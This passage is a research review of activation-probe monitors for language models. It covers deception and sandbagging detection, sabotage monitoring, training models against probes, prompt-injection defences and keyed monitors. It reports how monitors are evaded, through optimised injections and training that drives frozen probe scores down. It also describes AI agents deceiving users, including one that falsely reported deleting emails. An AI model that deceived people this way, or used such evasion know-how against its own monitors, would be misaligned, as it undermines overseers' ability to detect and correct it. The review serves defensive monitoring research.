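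The dense probe's near-perfect score is partly due to the SAEs, which helped the researchers clean its training data. In an early version of the data, only the harmless prompts contained questions. The researchers noticed this because one of the best SAE features responded to question marks, and they removed this and other formatting differences before the final comparison. The dense probe would presumably have done worse without the cleaning. Its AUROC of 0.999 also doesn't show how the two kinds of probe would compare on a harder shift.

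### What the gap says about SAE features

The DeepMind team cut back its research on SAEs after this and several other disappointing results, but researchers disagreed about what the experiment had tested. Neel Nanda, a member of the team, saw it as evidence against SAEs. He would have been happy with a sparse probe that performed almost as well as the dense one, but he took a large gap to mean that the SAEs had not found the right concepts, either because the SAEs were poor or because harmful intent was not a real concept inside the model.

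Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, replied that the experiment tested a different claim, that classifiers generalise better when they depend on a small set of sensible concepts. He doubts that even a perfect SAE would guarantee this, so he thinks the result reflects the limits of interpretability in general more than those of SAEs. He would rather test features that people have chosen.

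The reconstruction results support Nanda on one point, since the SAEs did lose information that mattered on new data. They do not show whether better SAEs would have reversed the outcome. The synthetic experiment by Barin-Pacela and colleagues comes closest to testing perfect features, and the true dictionary helped a great deal with new combinations. But the researchers designed those data around known concepts, and harmful intent may have no such clear description.

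A reader in the same discussion suggested that an SAE might learn a feature for the model's own notion of harm, which could overlap almost entirely with the benchmark's. A sparse probe on that feature would look excellent in training but fail wherever the two notions differ, so the feature could describe the model accurately and still be a poor monitor. The reader proposed testing features on how well they predict the model's own behavior, such as whether it will refuse.

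### A small set that exists but is hard to find

Smith and colleagues' dense probe had almost no room for improvement. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) studied a case in which a dense probe failed. They trained it on replies from Llama-3.1-8B in simple role-play scenarios that gave the model a chance to lie. After they removed ambiguous replies, 172 deceptive and 59 honest ones remained.

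Researchers tested the probe on three other datasets. In the first, the model acts as a trader and decides whether to admit in a report that it used insider information. In the second, it has already hidden such a trade, and someone asks it to confirm that it used no inside information. In the third, the model is told to underperform on some tasks (sandbagging). A probe on the full layer-15 activation, averaged over the reply, had AUROCs of 0.706, 0.874 and 0.606 on the three datasets.

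The activations contained the relevant information even where the original probe scored low. Yoo and Skapars showed this by computing the 100 leading principal components of the role-play activations and training a new probe on those components for each test dataset, using that dataset's own labels. These probes scored 0.936 or more on both insider-trading datasets and 0.869 on sandbagging. Training on the role-play examples must therefore have given the original probe a direction that did not generalize to these datasets.

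Next, the researchers looked for a subset of the 100 components that would let a probe trained on role-play labels work on the test dataset. Starting with none, they repeatedly added the component that most improved AUROC on labelled examples from the test dataset, stopping when no addition gained more than 0.001. They still trained the probe's weights on the role-play data, and they measured its AUROC on a part of the test dataset that the search had not used. On average, they selected 15 components for the insider-trading report, 8 for the confirmation and 14 for sandbagging.

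| Probe | Insider-trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Full activation, role-play labels | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 components chosen by a language model, role-play labels | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Components chosen with test labels, role-play labels for the weights | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| 100 components, test dataset's own labels | 0.936 | 0.869 |

A small set of directions can therefore come close to a probe trained on the test data itself. But the search is not a practical way to build a monitor, because it needs labelled examples from the new setting, and training a probe directly on those examples works slightly better. For this reason, Yoo and Skapars treat the search as an upper limit on what a good choice of components could achieve.

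They then tried simpler rules for finding the components. Choosing the ones with the most variance worked only on the confirmation dataset, where the original probe was already good. Choosing the ones the role-play probe weighted most heavily worked no better than using the full activation. Even ranking components by the weights of a probe trained on the test dataset was unreliable. It did well on the insider-trading report but fell below chance on sandbagging, because a component can separate honest from deceptive replies in both datasets but in opposite directions.

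The last method used GPT-5-mini to rate each of the 100 components. For each one, the model was given the eight role-play examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest, described how the two groups differed, and rated from 1 to 10 how useful the component would be for detecting deception elsewhere. The researchers kept the 19 components that scored 6, the highest score given, in two separate runs. This closed 78 percent of the gap between the original probe and the upper limit on the insider-trading report, but only 25 percent on sandbagging, where the resulting AUROC of 0.662 is too low for a useful monitor.

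Some of the language model's ratings made sense. A component that contrasted denying or deflecting with giving details scored 6, and the search had chosen it for two datasets. But for two datasets the search also chose a component that seemed to contrast medical leave with project updates. The language model rated it 3 and labeled it brittle, as a careful person probably would have.

The search also chose different components for different datasets. The final lists for the two insider-trading datasets have no components in common, although the scenarios are closely related. Each new setting may need its own small set. Or many sets might work about equally well, as with the interchangeable neurons in the tool-use study, and the search picked among them partly by luck. Testing random sets of components of the same size would help to decide between these explanations. Either way, there is no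 evidence that one short list would work everywhere.

Choosing components limits what the probe can learn from its training data, which is what matters for unfamiliar data. The finished monitor is still a single dense direction, so it is no smaller.

### One direction in 23 languages

The living-room feature stopped activating when the text was translated into French, but Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) found a signal that largely survives a change of language. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, they tested Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B in 23 languages, grouped by each language's share of a large web archive. The models refused 87.9 percent of harmful prompts in the ten languages with the most text, but only 43.9 percent in the six with the least, which include Swahili, Burmese and Yoruba.

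The researchers asked whether the models failed to detect harm in these languages or detected it but failed to refuse. They pooled prompts from the ten high-resource languages and subtracted the average activation for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones. This direction separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC above 0.85 in most of the 23 languages, and the weakest results were still far above chance. It worked even in languages where the model seldom refused, so a monitor could catch harmful requests that the model would answer.

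Harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower on average, so a threshold set on the other languages could miss many of them despite the high AUROC. One or two labelled examples of each class from the new language were often enough to set a better threshold. With so few examples, keeping the old direction and moving the threshold usually worked better than estimating a new direction.

Aziz and colleagues also tried a slightly larger classifier. They computed a harmfulness direction for each of the ten high-resource languages and fitted a logistic regression to an activation's coordinates in the ten-dimensional space those directions span. This classifier did better than the single direction on their own test prompts. On two outside benchmarks, MultiJail and IndoSafety, the single direction, calibrated with one example, was best for Qwen and Gemma. The larger classifier helped on Llama,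 but its balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on harmful and harmless prompts) was only 0.765 and 0.713. Gemma's best results were 0.933 and 0.902.

One direction is about as small as a probe can be, but its success is not clear evidence for small monitors, because it differs from the living-room probe in two ways. It is dense and does not depend on a dictionary feature that may respond only to English. It also comes from ten languages, and averaging over them tends to cancel whatever is peculiar to one, whereas the living-room probe learned only from English sentences. Training a sparse probe on the same ten languages would show which difference matters more.

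### Few features for each input, but different ones

The monitors described so far all learned from examples of what they were meant to catch. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) instead trained detectors only on harmless data, to learn what harmless activations look like and flag anything unusual. Because the training data contains no attacks, a new kind of attack should be no less familiar to the detector than a known one.

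It is hard to measure how unusual an input is in thousands of dimensions, because every point tends to be far from every other. Chen and colleagues argue that the problem is easier than it looks, since similar inputs activate largely the same few SAE features. They clustered harmless examples, took the features most often active in each cluster, and counted the principal components needed to explain 90 percent of the variance. In five model families, the median count was between 17.5 and 40.5, compared with 16,384 features in a typical dictionary. However, the relevant features differ between clusters. In one example, each cluster had a list of 200 features, and the lists together covered about 3,000.

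The paper's simplest detector, FreqMask-KM, first finds the cluster whose average is closest to a new input. It then adds up the differences between the input and that average, using only the features most often active in the harmless data as a whole. On five models with 8 to 26 billion parameters, its mean AUROC over three kinds of unsafe content ranged from 0.856 to 0.937. A linear probe trained with unsafe examples reached 0.972 to 0.993.

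Giving each cluster its own list of its most frequent features lowered the average AUROC from 0.904 to 0.790, although separate lists should help if the useful features differ between inputs. The average probably fell because an unusual input stands out by activating features that are normally silent in its cluster, and these lists omit them. Learning each list, along with small adjustments to the SAE, raised the average to 0.909. But a mixture of Gaussian distributions fitted to the raw activations, with no sparse features, scored 0.903. Sparsity may explain why detection works in so many dimensions, but a detector can benefit from it without using a sparse list.

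The approach also has a serious weakness, because new harmless data are unusual too. When Chen and colleagues added harmless text from two new sources to the test, FreqMask-KM's AUROC fell to between 0.265 and 0.750 across six models. On three of them it was below 0.5, meaning the detector tended to score harmless text as more suspicious than unsafe text. Adjusting the scores in each cluster with labels for 1 percent of the unsafe examples and 1 percent of the new harmless ones raised AUROC to at least 0.962. But the labelled examples came from the same sources as the test data, so the data were no longer unfamiliar after the adjustment.

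### Larger probes and more data

Sparse and dense probes are both small by machine-learning standards. If restricting a probe makes it more robust, making it more complex should make it less robust. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 probes to predict whether an answer from Llama-3.1-8B or Gemma-2-9B was correct. Their ProbeDrift framework keeps the number of training examples at 1,800 and makes the training data progressively less like the test data. The score is 1 for a probe that ranks answers by correctness as well as possible and 0 for one that ranks them at random.

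A small neural network reading a middle layer of Llama scored 0.63 on short answers when the data was familiar. It scored 0.46 when trained on a mixture of other datasets, including some for the same task, and between 0.26 and 0.35 when the training and test data differed more. The same network reading the last layer scored 0.54 on familiar data but only between −0.14 and 0.18 under those larger differences. Averaging over the answer's tokens also worked better on unfamiliar data than reading only the last token, although the two methods were almost equal on familiar data.

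With the layer held fixed, a probe's complexity made little difference to how well it carried over to other datasets, except that linear probes could be substantially less robust depending on how they were trained. This fits poorly with the view that simple probes generalize well because they learn simple rules. It doesn't contradict the strong result for linear probes on harmful intent, because correctness is a different target and the training procedure mattered. Probes trained on one dataset failed on another even where linear probes fitted separately to each dataset did well. Yoo and Skapars found the same pattern for deception.

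On short answers, a baseline that needs no training was harder to beat than any alternative architecture. This baseline, the probability the language model gave to its own answer, scored 0.57 for Llama and 0.64 for Gemma. Only one trained method beat it on unfamiliar data, and only for Llama under the mildest shift. On long answers the baseline was useless, and the trained probes were also close to chance after a shift. The long-answer results depended considerably on how the researchers judged correctness.

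In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) used the largest probes in this comparison. They assembled 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of data, labelled by whether the last reply contains a statement that the model should know to be false. They then tested the probes on a different problem, catching AI agents that secretly pursue a harmful side task while working on an ordinary one. After each action, they inserted a question, such as whether the agent had done anything the user did not ask for, and compared the probe's scores for the answers "yes" and "no".

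The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena, a benchmark for this kind of sabotage, compared with 0.977 for the best language-model monitor that read only the agent's actions. On most of the larger models, the four types of probe scored within 0.05 of one another. They differed most clearly on Kimi K3, a large open-weight model. All four types read six layers.

| Probe | Tokens read | Trained weights | AUROC on Kimi K3 |
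|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Last token | 43,014 | 0.89 |
| Small neural networks | Last token | 11.0 million | 0.94 |
| Covariance probe | Last question and reply | 5.5 million | 0.98 |
| Axial probe (a small transformer) | Last question and reply | 8.1 million | 0.98 |

The covariance probe had half as many weights as the neural networks but did better, so reading more tokens seems to have mattered more than size. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers chose the training settings on another model, and those settings suited the neural networks poorly on Kimi K3. The linear probes might also have improved with a higher learning rate than any the researchers tried. In a third kind of test, on false statements by Chinese models about politically sensitive topics, all four types of monitor scored at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest.

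Increasing the training data from 39,000 to about 153,000 transcripts raised AUROC for all four probe types on all three models, though by no more than 0.026 in eleven of the twelve combinations. On two of the models, the axial probe gained more than the linear one, which suggests that large probes make better use of plentiful data. With 6,000 transcripts, drawing on several families instead of one raised AUROC by up to 0.049, but with 39,000 it made almost no difference whether they came from 14 families or 28. The families may be less varied than their number suggests, since about three-quarters of the transcripts share a format in which a follow-up question asks the model about its earlier answer.

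The wording around an example can matter more than either. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 deception probes and found that the choice of system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) explained 70.6 percent of the variation in their performance, far more than the training data, the layer or the pooling rule. It concludes that organisations should build probes for specific kinds of deception instead of looking for a universal detector. The sabotage results suggest this is somewhat too pessimistic for large models with plenty of training data. On Qwen3.5-2B, though, changing the follow-up question moved a probe's AUROC by as much as 0.33, compared with at most 0.06 on Qwen3.5 models with 9 billion parameters or more.

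Performance on unfamiliar data therefore seems to depend less on a monitor's size than on how closely its training data matches the data it sees in use. On most of the larger models in the sabotage tests, probes with a few tens of thousands of weights came within 0.05 AUROC of probes with millions. Replacing role-play labels with labels from the sandbagging dataset raised a linear probe's AUROC by 0.26. Restricting the probe to the right 14 components raised it nearly as much, but finding those components required the same sandbagging labels. Where possible, collecting a few hundred labelled examples from the setting where a monitor will run is probably worth doing before changing the monitor's size.

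## Tests under deliberate pressure

Labelled examples from the setting where a monitor runs help less once users try to evade it or a developer trains the model against its score. Researchers have caused several kinds of probes, including those for Gemini, to miss what they were meant to detect.

None of the relevant training and defence studies varied the number of features, k, under pressure while keeping everything else the same, so they don't show whether a probe on 16 features fails sooner than a dense one. The claim that small monitors are easier to defeat rests on theory and indirect evidence, both of which are mixed.

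### Why theory gives two answers

A small monitor has fewer features to lose. In the earlier calculation, losing two features removed most of a 4-feature monitor's recall but very little of a 64-feature monitor's. But an attacker isn't necessarily limited to a fixed number of features, and whether a small monitor is more vulnerable depends on what limits the attacker.

Suppose a monitor averages k features, each of which is 0 on harmless prompts and 1 on harmful ones. If an attacker can lower the features by a total of 0.5, a one-feature monitor's score on a harmful prompt falls from 1 to 0.5, but a 16-feature monitor's score falls only to 0.97. If the attacker can instead lower every feature by 0.1, both scores fall to 0.9, so the extra features give no protection.

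Extra features can even weaken a monitor. Suppose only 4 of the 16 respond to harmful prompts and the other 12 average 0 on all prompts. Harmful prompts then score 0.25, and lowering every feature by 0.1 reduces that score to 0.15. This removes 40 percent of the gap between harmful and harmless prompts, compared with 10 percent for the one-feature monitor.

Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, describe how the best defence for a linear classifier depends on the attack. Spreading the weights evenly over many inputs is best when the attacker's total change is limited, while sparse weights are best when the attacker can change every input a little. They tested the first case on spam filters using 200 word features and malicious-PDF detectors using 114 features. The classifier with the most even weights lost accuracy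 most slowly as the attacker changed more features. A compromise between even and sparse weights was still reasonably secure and used far fewer features.

Results from other fields are also mixed. In tests on images of handwritten digits, *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* (2018) found sparse linear classifiers more robust than dense ones when an attack could change every pixel slightly, but no better or slightly worse when the limit was on the overall size of the change. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) reports that attacks on network-intrusion detectors succeeded much more often as the number of input features grew from 12 to 123, apart from an initial dip. In *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (2026), detectors with a full set of features were harder to defeat than ones with seven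 surface features. Even with the full set, though, successful attacks relied on a few influential features that were easy to change, so the choice of features can matter as much as their number.

It is unclear which limit best describes an attack on a language model. A user can change activations only by changing words, and one new word can shift thousands of coordinates of h and many SAE features at once. In the earlier calculation, extra features gave little protection if they all failed together.

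### Training against one probe or sixteen

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) used probe scores to train models to be less harmful or more honest. The harmfulness experiments used a version of Llama-3-8B with its refusals removed and a version of Mistral-7B that had never learned to refuse. The honesty experiments used Qwen3-14B. Training changed only small matrices (LoRA adapters) added to the attention and MLP parts of every layer.

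At each step, the model wrote responses to 16 prompts, the probes scored the activations, and the researchers adjusted the adapters to lower the scores. A penalty kept the model's answers to ordinary instructions close to the original model's. The harmfulness probes read one layer, and the dishonesty probes read 16 layers.

The main comparison was between a single linear probe and a set of 16 non-linear probes. The linear probe reads h directly. The non-linear probes share a layer of learned features, and the set flags a token if any of the 16 does.

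Updating the probes mattered much more than how many there were. When the researchers kept the probes frozen, training reduced the probe penalty to zero, but harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1 for both models and both kinds of detector. When they refitted the probes after every step, harmfulness fell substantially. They then chose the least harmful version of each model that kept at least 95 percent of its original average score on tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction following.

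Models that became less harmful did not always behave better. At most 1 percent of their responses to harmful requests were explicit refusals. Many changed the subject, only appeared to comply or broke down into repetitive text, especially on Mistral. One request for a bomb-making tutorial produced a recipe for chicken fajitas. The usefulness benchmarks would not detect this because they contain no harmful requests. After the honesty training, by contrast, responses stayed coherent and on topic.

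The set of 16 probes did have some advantage over the single probe. Llama was less harmful with the set at the same level of usefulness. On a test of whether Qwen3-14B contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, the honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe, 0.70 with the 16 non-linear probes and 0.75 with a set of linear probes. Each score comes from only 100 prompts, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

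The same study comes closest to a controlled test of size. On Mistral, the researchers trained against 1, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 non-linear probes and held everything else fixed. The trade-off between harmfulness and usefulness was almost the same each time, though 64 probes did slightly better. A single linear probe did about as well. But the experiment varied the number of probes rather than k. It also measured how well the probes improved the model when the researchers kept refitting them, so it doesn't show how long an unchanged monitor would have lasted.

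### Whether fresh probes still work

An earlier study also found little benefit from using more probes. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, trained Gemma-3-1B against either one linear probe or ten, each fitted to a different set of 500 examples. In one method, the probes scored five candidate responses for toxicity, and the model learned to prefer the least toxic to the most toxic. This reduced the share of toxic responses from 23 percent to 14 percent with one probe and 15 percent with ten. With a text classifier in place of the probes, the share fell to 11 percent.

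In the other method, the model learned to imitate toxic comments while a penalty discouraged activations that the probes scored as toxic. Toxicity rose from 22 to 38 percent without the penalty and to 35 percent with it, whether the penalty used one probe or ten.

Both studies then fitted new probes to the trained models, and the table shows the new probes' AUROC. The reference is the original model in the first three rows and a Gemma model trained without probes in the last two.

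| Model and property | Reference | Trained against one probe | Trained against several |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, harmfulness | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3-8B, harmfulness | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3-14B, dishonesty | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-1B, toxicity (preferences) | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-1B, toxicity (imitation with penalty) | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

So fresh probes still found the property in every case. The low score of 0.77 comes from the model trained on the text classifier's preferences. Wehner and Fritz suggest that training a model on a probe's preferences makes it more likely to keep the information the probe uses. But they ran each condition only once and describe their results as noisy.

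The harmfulness probes in the table were run on responses from an existing dataset. The results show that the trained models still represent harm in text they are given, but they are weaker evidence that a probe would catch the models' own harmful behaviour.

Although the information was still there, the frozen harmfulness probes failed because training lowered the scores of harmful and harmless responses together, until the harmful ones fell below the fixed threshold. Wehner and Fritz think something similar happened in their imitation experiment, where a probe used in training still had an AUROC of 0.942. An operator might notice such a shift by tracking the scores of ordinary harmless prompts, and could then reset the threshold. This tracking needs no new labels if nearly all traffic is harmless.

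Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, reduced the pressure on the probe in a different way. They trained Gemma-3-12B to correct its own false claims, using reward probes that read a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the trained model's text. The trained model could therefore influence the score only through what it wrote. With probes also flagging doubtful claims during use, it made 58 percent fewer false claims than the original. Better first answers accounted for 10 of those 58 points, and corrections prompted by the probes accounted for the rest.

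They also argue, much as Gurnee and colleagues did for sparse probes, that a very simple probe has less capacity to learn the wrong thing than a large reward model. They didn't test this by comparing small and large probes.

Some people think developers should never train against interpretability tools, because models could learn to defeat the tools used to check them. In *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training*, Neel Nanda (2026) says he does not know whether using such methods on frontier models would do more good than harm, but thinks it would be a mistake not to find out. The fresh-probe results are mildly reassuring, though they come from short training runs on models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

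### A 10-head probe and a 300-head probe

*BASIS* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that contains both a small probe and a large one. It is designed to stop prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document or web page that a model is processing. Models often ignore such instructions, so blocking every document that contains them would stop a lot of legitimate work. One probe detects whether an injection is present, and another predicts whether the model will obey it. BASIS rejects the input only if both scores are high.

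Both probes read attention heads, the units that make up each layer's attention mechanism. For each head, BASIS takes the last token's total attention to the developer's instructions and the data, and measures the share that goes to the instructions. On Qwen3-8B, the presence probe needs only about 10 heads per task, while the obedience probe typically uses 100 to 300.

Qin and colleagues tested BASIS on a film-review task, first with ordinary injections and then with ones optimised against the probes' scores. They used two attack methods against each probe, with 50 examples per combination.

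| Injections | Successful injections caught | Share of all injections that got through |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94% | 0.6% |
| Aimed at the larger probe, first method | 73.3% | 24% |
| Aimed at the larger probe, second method | 100% | 0% |
| Aimed at the small probe, first method | 100% | 0% |
| Aimed at the small probe, second method | 100% | 0% |

Only the larger probe weakened, although the simple argument against small monitors implies the opposite. The small probe held up even though an attacker could have got through by lowering its score far enough, regardless of the larger probe's output.

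The two probes perform different tasks, though, so the comparison doesn't isolate size. Detecting an injection was easy, with an AUROC of 1.00 on ordinary data. Predicting obedience was harder and needed more heads, and this difficulty may explain both the larger probe and its weaker result. The samples are also small, so catching 50 out of 50 is consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 6 percent.

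Qin and colleagues also varied the number of heads, k, but only on ordinary data. The presence probe's AUROC stayed at 1.00 as k fell sharply, then dropped to chance once too few heads remained. The obedience probe's AUROC declined gradually. Repeating the adaptive tests at each of these sizes would directly test whether k matters under pressure.

### What a secret key adds

A probe's size may matter less than whether an attacker can predict what it measures. In *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking*, Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor that uses a secret direction in the model's activations. They chose the direction at random using a secret key, then fine-tuned the model so that its activations line up with that direction when it writes something harmful and point away from it otherwise. The monitor measures the similarity between the activations and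 the secret direction, averaged over the response with more weight on later tokens.

One experiment on Qwen2.5-7B compared a keyed monitor with an ordinary probe trained on the same data and layers. The attackers knew how each monitor worked and could build their own versions, but they did not have the key and could not query the monitor in use. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the ordinary probe missed 93 percent of harmful responses and the keyed monitor missed 37 percent. Two monitors based on separate language models missed 85 and 79 percent.

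Both activation monitors are small, so the gap between them is evidence that secrecy helps but doesn't show what size a monitor should be. The key is only a partial defence. The 37 percent is an average over pairs of keys, and results for individual pairs ranged from 24 to 59 percent. Aremu and colleagues make no claims about attackers who can query the monitor. The ordinary probe also did better on one of four kinds of attack prepared without knowledge of the monitor, missing 33 percent of harmful responses while the keyed monitor missed 46 percent.

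A keyed monitor also requires changing the model, which lowered the model's scores on mathematics and coding tests by about one to two percentage points. Because the monitor's direction is random, no one could tell anything about what it detects by inspecting its weights.

### Replacing a monitor that has failed

The best argument for a small monitor under pressure may be that people can repair it quickly. If one of five named features stops responding, someone can identify and replace it.

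Retraining is also cheap. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the data for a probe that grades responses cost about $2.43, for 500 responses with 3,766 labels. Reducing the training set from 1,000 questions to 100 lowered the probe's macro F1 only from 0.834 to 0.805. In the harmfulness experiments, the refitted probes kept working as training signals while the frozen ones failed, which suggests that frequent refitting is worthwhile.

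Sparse probes are easy to inspect and quick to retrain after a failure. Dense linear probes are also quick to retrain, so only the ease of inspection depends on having few named features. Retraining also requires someone to notice the failure and collect examples of it, which is difficult if they relied on the monitor to find them.

A new probe may also share the old one's weaknesses. The attacks that got past the ordinary probe 93 percent of the time had been prepared against a separately trained copy. A low cosine similarity between probes, such as the average of 0.25 among Wehner and Fritz's ten toxicity probes, may therefore not mean that one can safely replace another. A replacement probably needs training examples from the attack, or a new key, to be useful afterward. Changing the key means fine-tuning the model again, which took Aremu and colleagues about four hours on one graphics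 processor for a 7-billion-parameter model.

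## Strict false-alarm limits, rare events and deployed monitors

Most people who use a language model are not trying to get past its monitor, but there are so many of them that even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms. Suppose 100 of a million conversations are harmful. A monitor with 60 percent recall and a 1 percent false-alarm rate would catch 60 of them and also flag about 10,000 harmless conversations, so only about one alarm in 168 would be real. At two minutes per alarm, a team would need about 335 hours to review them all.

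AUROC does not reflect this problem, because it does not depend on how rare harmful conversations are. If the scores of both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread, this monitor has an AUROC of 0.97. Reducing false alarms to 60 would require a stricter threshold that flags only 0.006 percent of harmless conversations, and recall would fall to about 10 percent.

AUROC can also rank monitors in the wrong order for use at low false-alarm rates. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) tested a probe from the company Reflection AI on 1,000 harmful cybersecurity requests and 750 harmless ones. The probe's AUROC of 0.962 was higher than those of three language-model classifiers, which scored 0.948 to 0.957. But at false-alarm rates below 10 percent, all three classifiers did better on average. At the stricter threshold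 setting, the probe caught 67.6 percent of the harmful requests and wrongly flagged 15 of the harmless ones. GLM-5.3 Flash, one of the classifiers, caught 62.2 percent and wrongly flagged 2.

### A deception probe at three thresholds

In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) had AI agents carry out tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment apps. Each task put the agent under pressure, such as a corrupted file or a notice from a supposed authority. A language-model judge compared the agent's report with its actions. In one run, an agent used up its search quota and deleted nothing, but told the user that it had deleted every eligible email thread.

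A linear probe for false claims like this one had an AUROC of 0.979 on runs by Gemini models, 37 with false claims and 295 without. The last column of the table also includes concealment and evasive wording, and the detector for all three kinds of deception had an AUROC of 0.943.

| False-alarm rate per harmless turn | Runs with false claims caught | Runs with any deception caught |
|---|---|---|
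| 1% | 18.9% (7 of 37) | 17.9% (7 of 39) |
| 2% | 56.8% (21 of 37) | 35.9% (14 of 39) |
| 5% | 100% (37 of 37) | 74.4% (29 of 39) |

Raising the permitted false-alarm rate from 1 to 2 percent tripled the number of false claims caught. These figures are uncertain, since catching 21 of 37 false claims is consistent with a true recall of about 40 to 73 percent.

The false-alarm rates are per turn, while recall is per run. The benchmark's runs average 16 turns, so if false alarms were independent across turns, a rate of 2 percent per turn would flag 28 percent of honest runs. The real share was probably much lower. If the AUROC of 0.979 was calculated over whole runs, which seems likely from the counts, no more than about 5 percent of honest runs can have crossed that threshold, and the false alarms must have been concentrated in those few runs. An operator needs the rate per run because one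 false alarm is enough to interrupt a task.

Zhang and colleagues replayed the Gemini transcripts through an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and applied the probe to that model's activations rather than to those of the agents that made the false claims. The experiment therefore shows that a second model's activations can reveal a false report, but not that the deceiving model's own activations would.

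### Intent or topic

A security team may ask a model to analyse a piece of malware that a criminal wants help adapting and releasing. The two requests share a topic and much of their vocabulary, so a probe that has learned to recognise dangerous topics will flag both. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) tested this with 450 pairs of similarly worded requests on the same topic, one harmful and one legitimate.

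Schwarz trained probes on five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, using ordinary harmful and harmless requests, and set each threshold to catch about 95 percent of the harmful ones. The main probe used the direction between the two class averages. Its AUROC was at least 0.996 for every model on broad test data, but fell to between 0.70 and 0.86 on the 70 pairs of the main test. The table shows the results at the original thresholds.

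| Probe | Harmful requests caught | Legitimate twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between class averages | 94–100% | 69–99% |
| Logistic regression and two kinds of nonlinear classifier | 20–67% | 0–21% |
| Probes fitted to a broader collection, corrected for how activations vary | 87–97% | 13–26% |

The first probe would have passed a standard check for overblocking, because it flagged at most 1.2 percent of the harmless prompts in XSTest. It also scored the harmful request above its harmless twin in 83 to 93 percent of pairs, so its scores partly reflected intent. But scores varied so much between pairs that no single threshold worked well. Even with thresholds refitted on other matched pairs, the average of the false-alarm and miss rates was 23 to 33 percent.

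Nonlinear classifiers did not solve the problem, which suggests that the probes' size was not the main cause. Training data mattered more. Probes trained on matched pairs reached AUROCs of 0.98 or more on new pairs from the same set. The probes in the last row of the table were not trained on the pairs, but on about 3,000 requests in 43 harmful and harmless categories. They also averaged activations over tokens, while the others took the maximum of each coordinate separately, which can worsen dense probes' performance. Pooling may therefore explain some of the last-row probes' advantage.

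Matching the topics also left some clues in the wording. Text classifiers trained on the pairs, with no access to activations, had AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.96.

### An old threshold on a new model

Developers often replace their models, and retraining every probe each time takes work. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, the developer's chat model and a distilled model trained on reasoning written by a stronger model.

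The direction separating safe from unsafe prompts rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but this hardly affected the ranking, with AUROC changing by between −0.015 and +0.053 across two sets of prompts. Nabi had found a larger rotation after reinforcement learning, which suggested that a one-direction monitor might need refitting. Tsatsos found no clear relation between the angle and the change in AUROC, so it is better to test the old probe directly than to judge it by the angle.

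The thresholds were less dependable. At the default setting, the probes flagged 29 to 42 percent of harmless prompts that sound harmful, even on the base models they were trained on, and 38 to 68 percent on the distilled models. A threshold that caught 90 percent of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19 to 34 percent of those in another benchmark.

A threshold can also turn out stricter than intended. Alfano and colleagues set their probe's threshold to flag at most 5 percent of harmless sessions in their validation data. At that setting, the probe flagged 5.7 percent of harmless cybersecurity requests but 0.56 percent of ordinary coding sessions. An operator could have loosened the threshold for coding sessions and caught more misuse.

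Checking that a monitor meets a strict false-alarm limit takes a lot of harmless data. A probe that flags none of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts could still have a true false-alarm rate of 1.5 percent. An operator who sees no false alarms in about 3,000 harmless conversations can be fairly confident that the rate is below 0.1 percent. The same confidence in a rate below 0.01 percent takes about 30,000 harmless conversations with no false alarms.

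### Training from one to ten examples

If the behaviour a monitor should catch is rare, there may be few examples to train on. Tyagi and Heimersheim trained probes on as few as one positive example to spot spam with Gemma-2-9B and dishonest answers with Llama-3.3-70B. They compared balanced training sets with sets that kept all the available negative examples, 1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty.

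The extra negatives helped most when positives were scarcest. With 1 to 10 positives, they raised the average AUROC of the five best probes by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on dishonesty. Recall at a 1 percent false-alarm rate rose by 9.3 percentage points on spam and 3.4 on dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the gain in AUROC almost disappeared. The benefit did not clearly carry over to new data. For spam probes tested on text messages instead of emails, the extra negatives raised AUROC by 0.012 but lowered recall by 3.1 points.

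Doubling the number of positives with spam written by GPT-4o-mini helped the best probes about as much as doubling it with real spam. When the generated spam increased the number of positives ten or twenty times, most probes got worse, apparently because they began to learn GPT-4o-mini's style.

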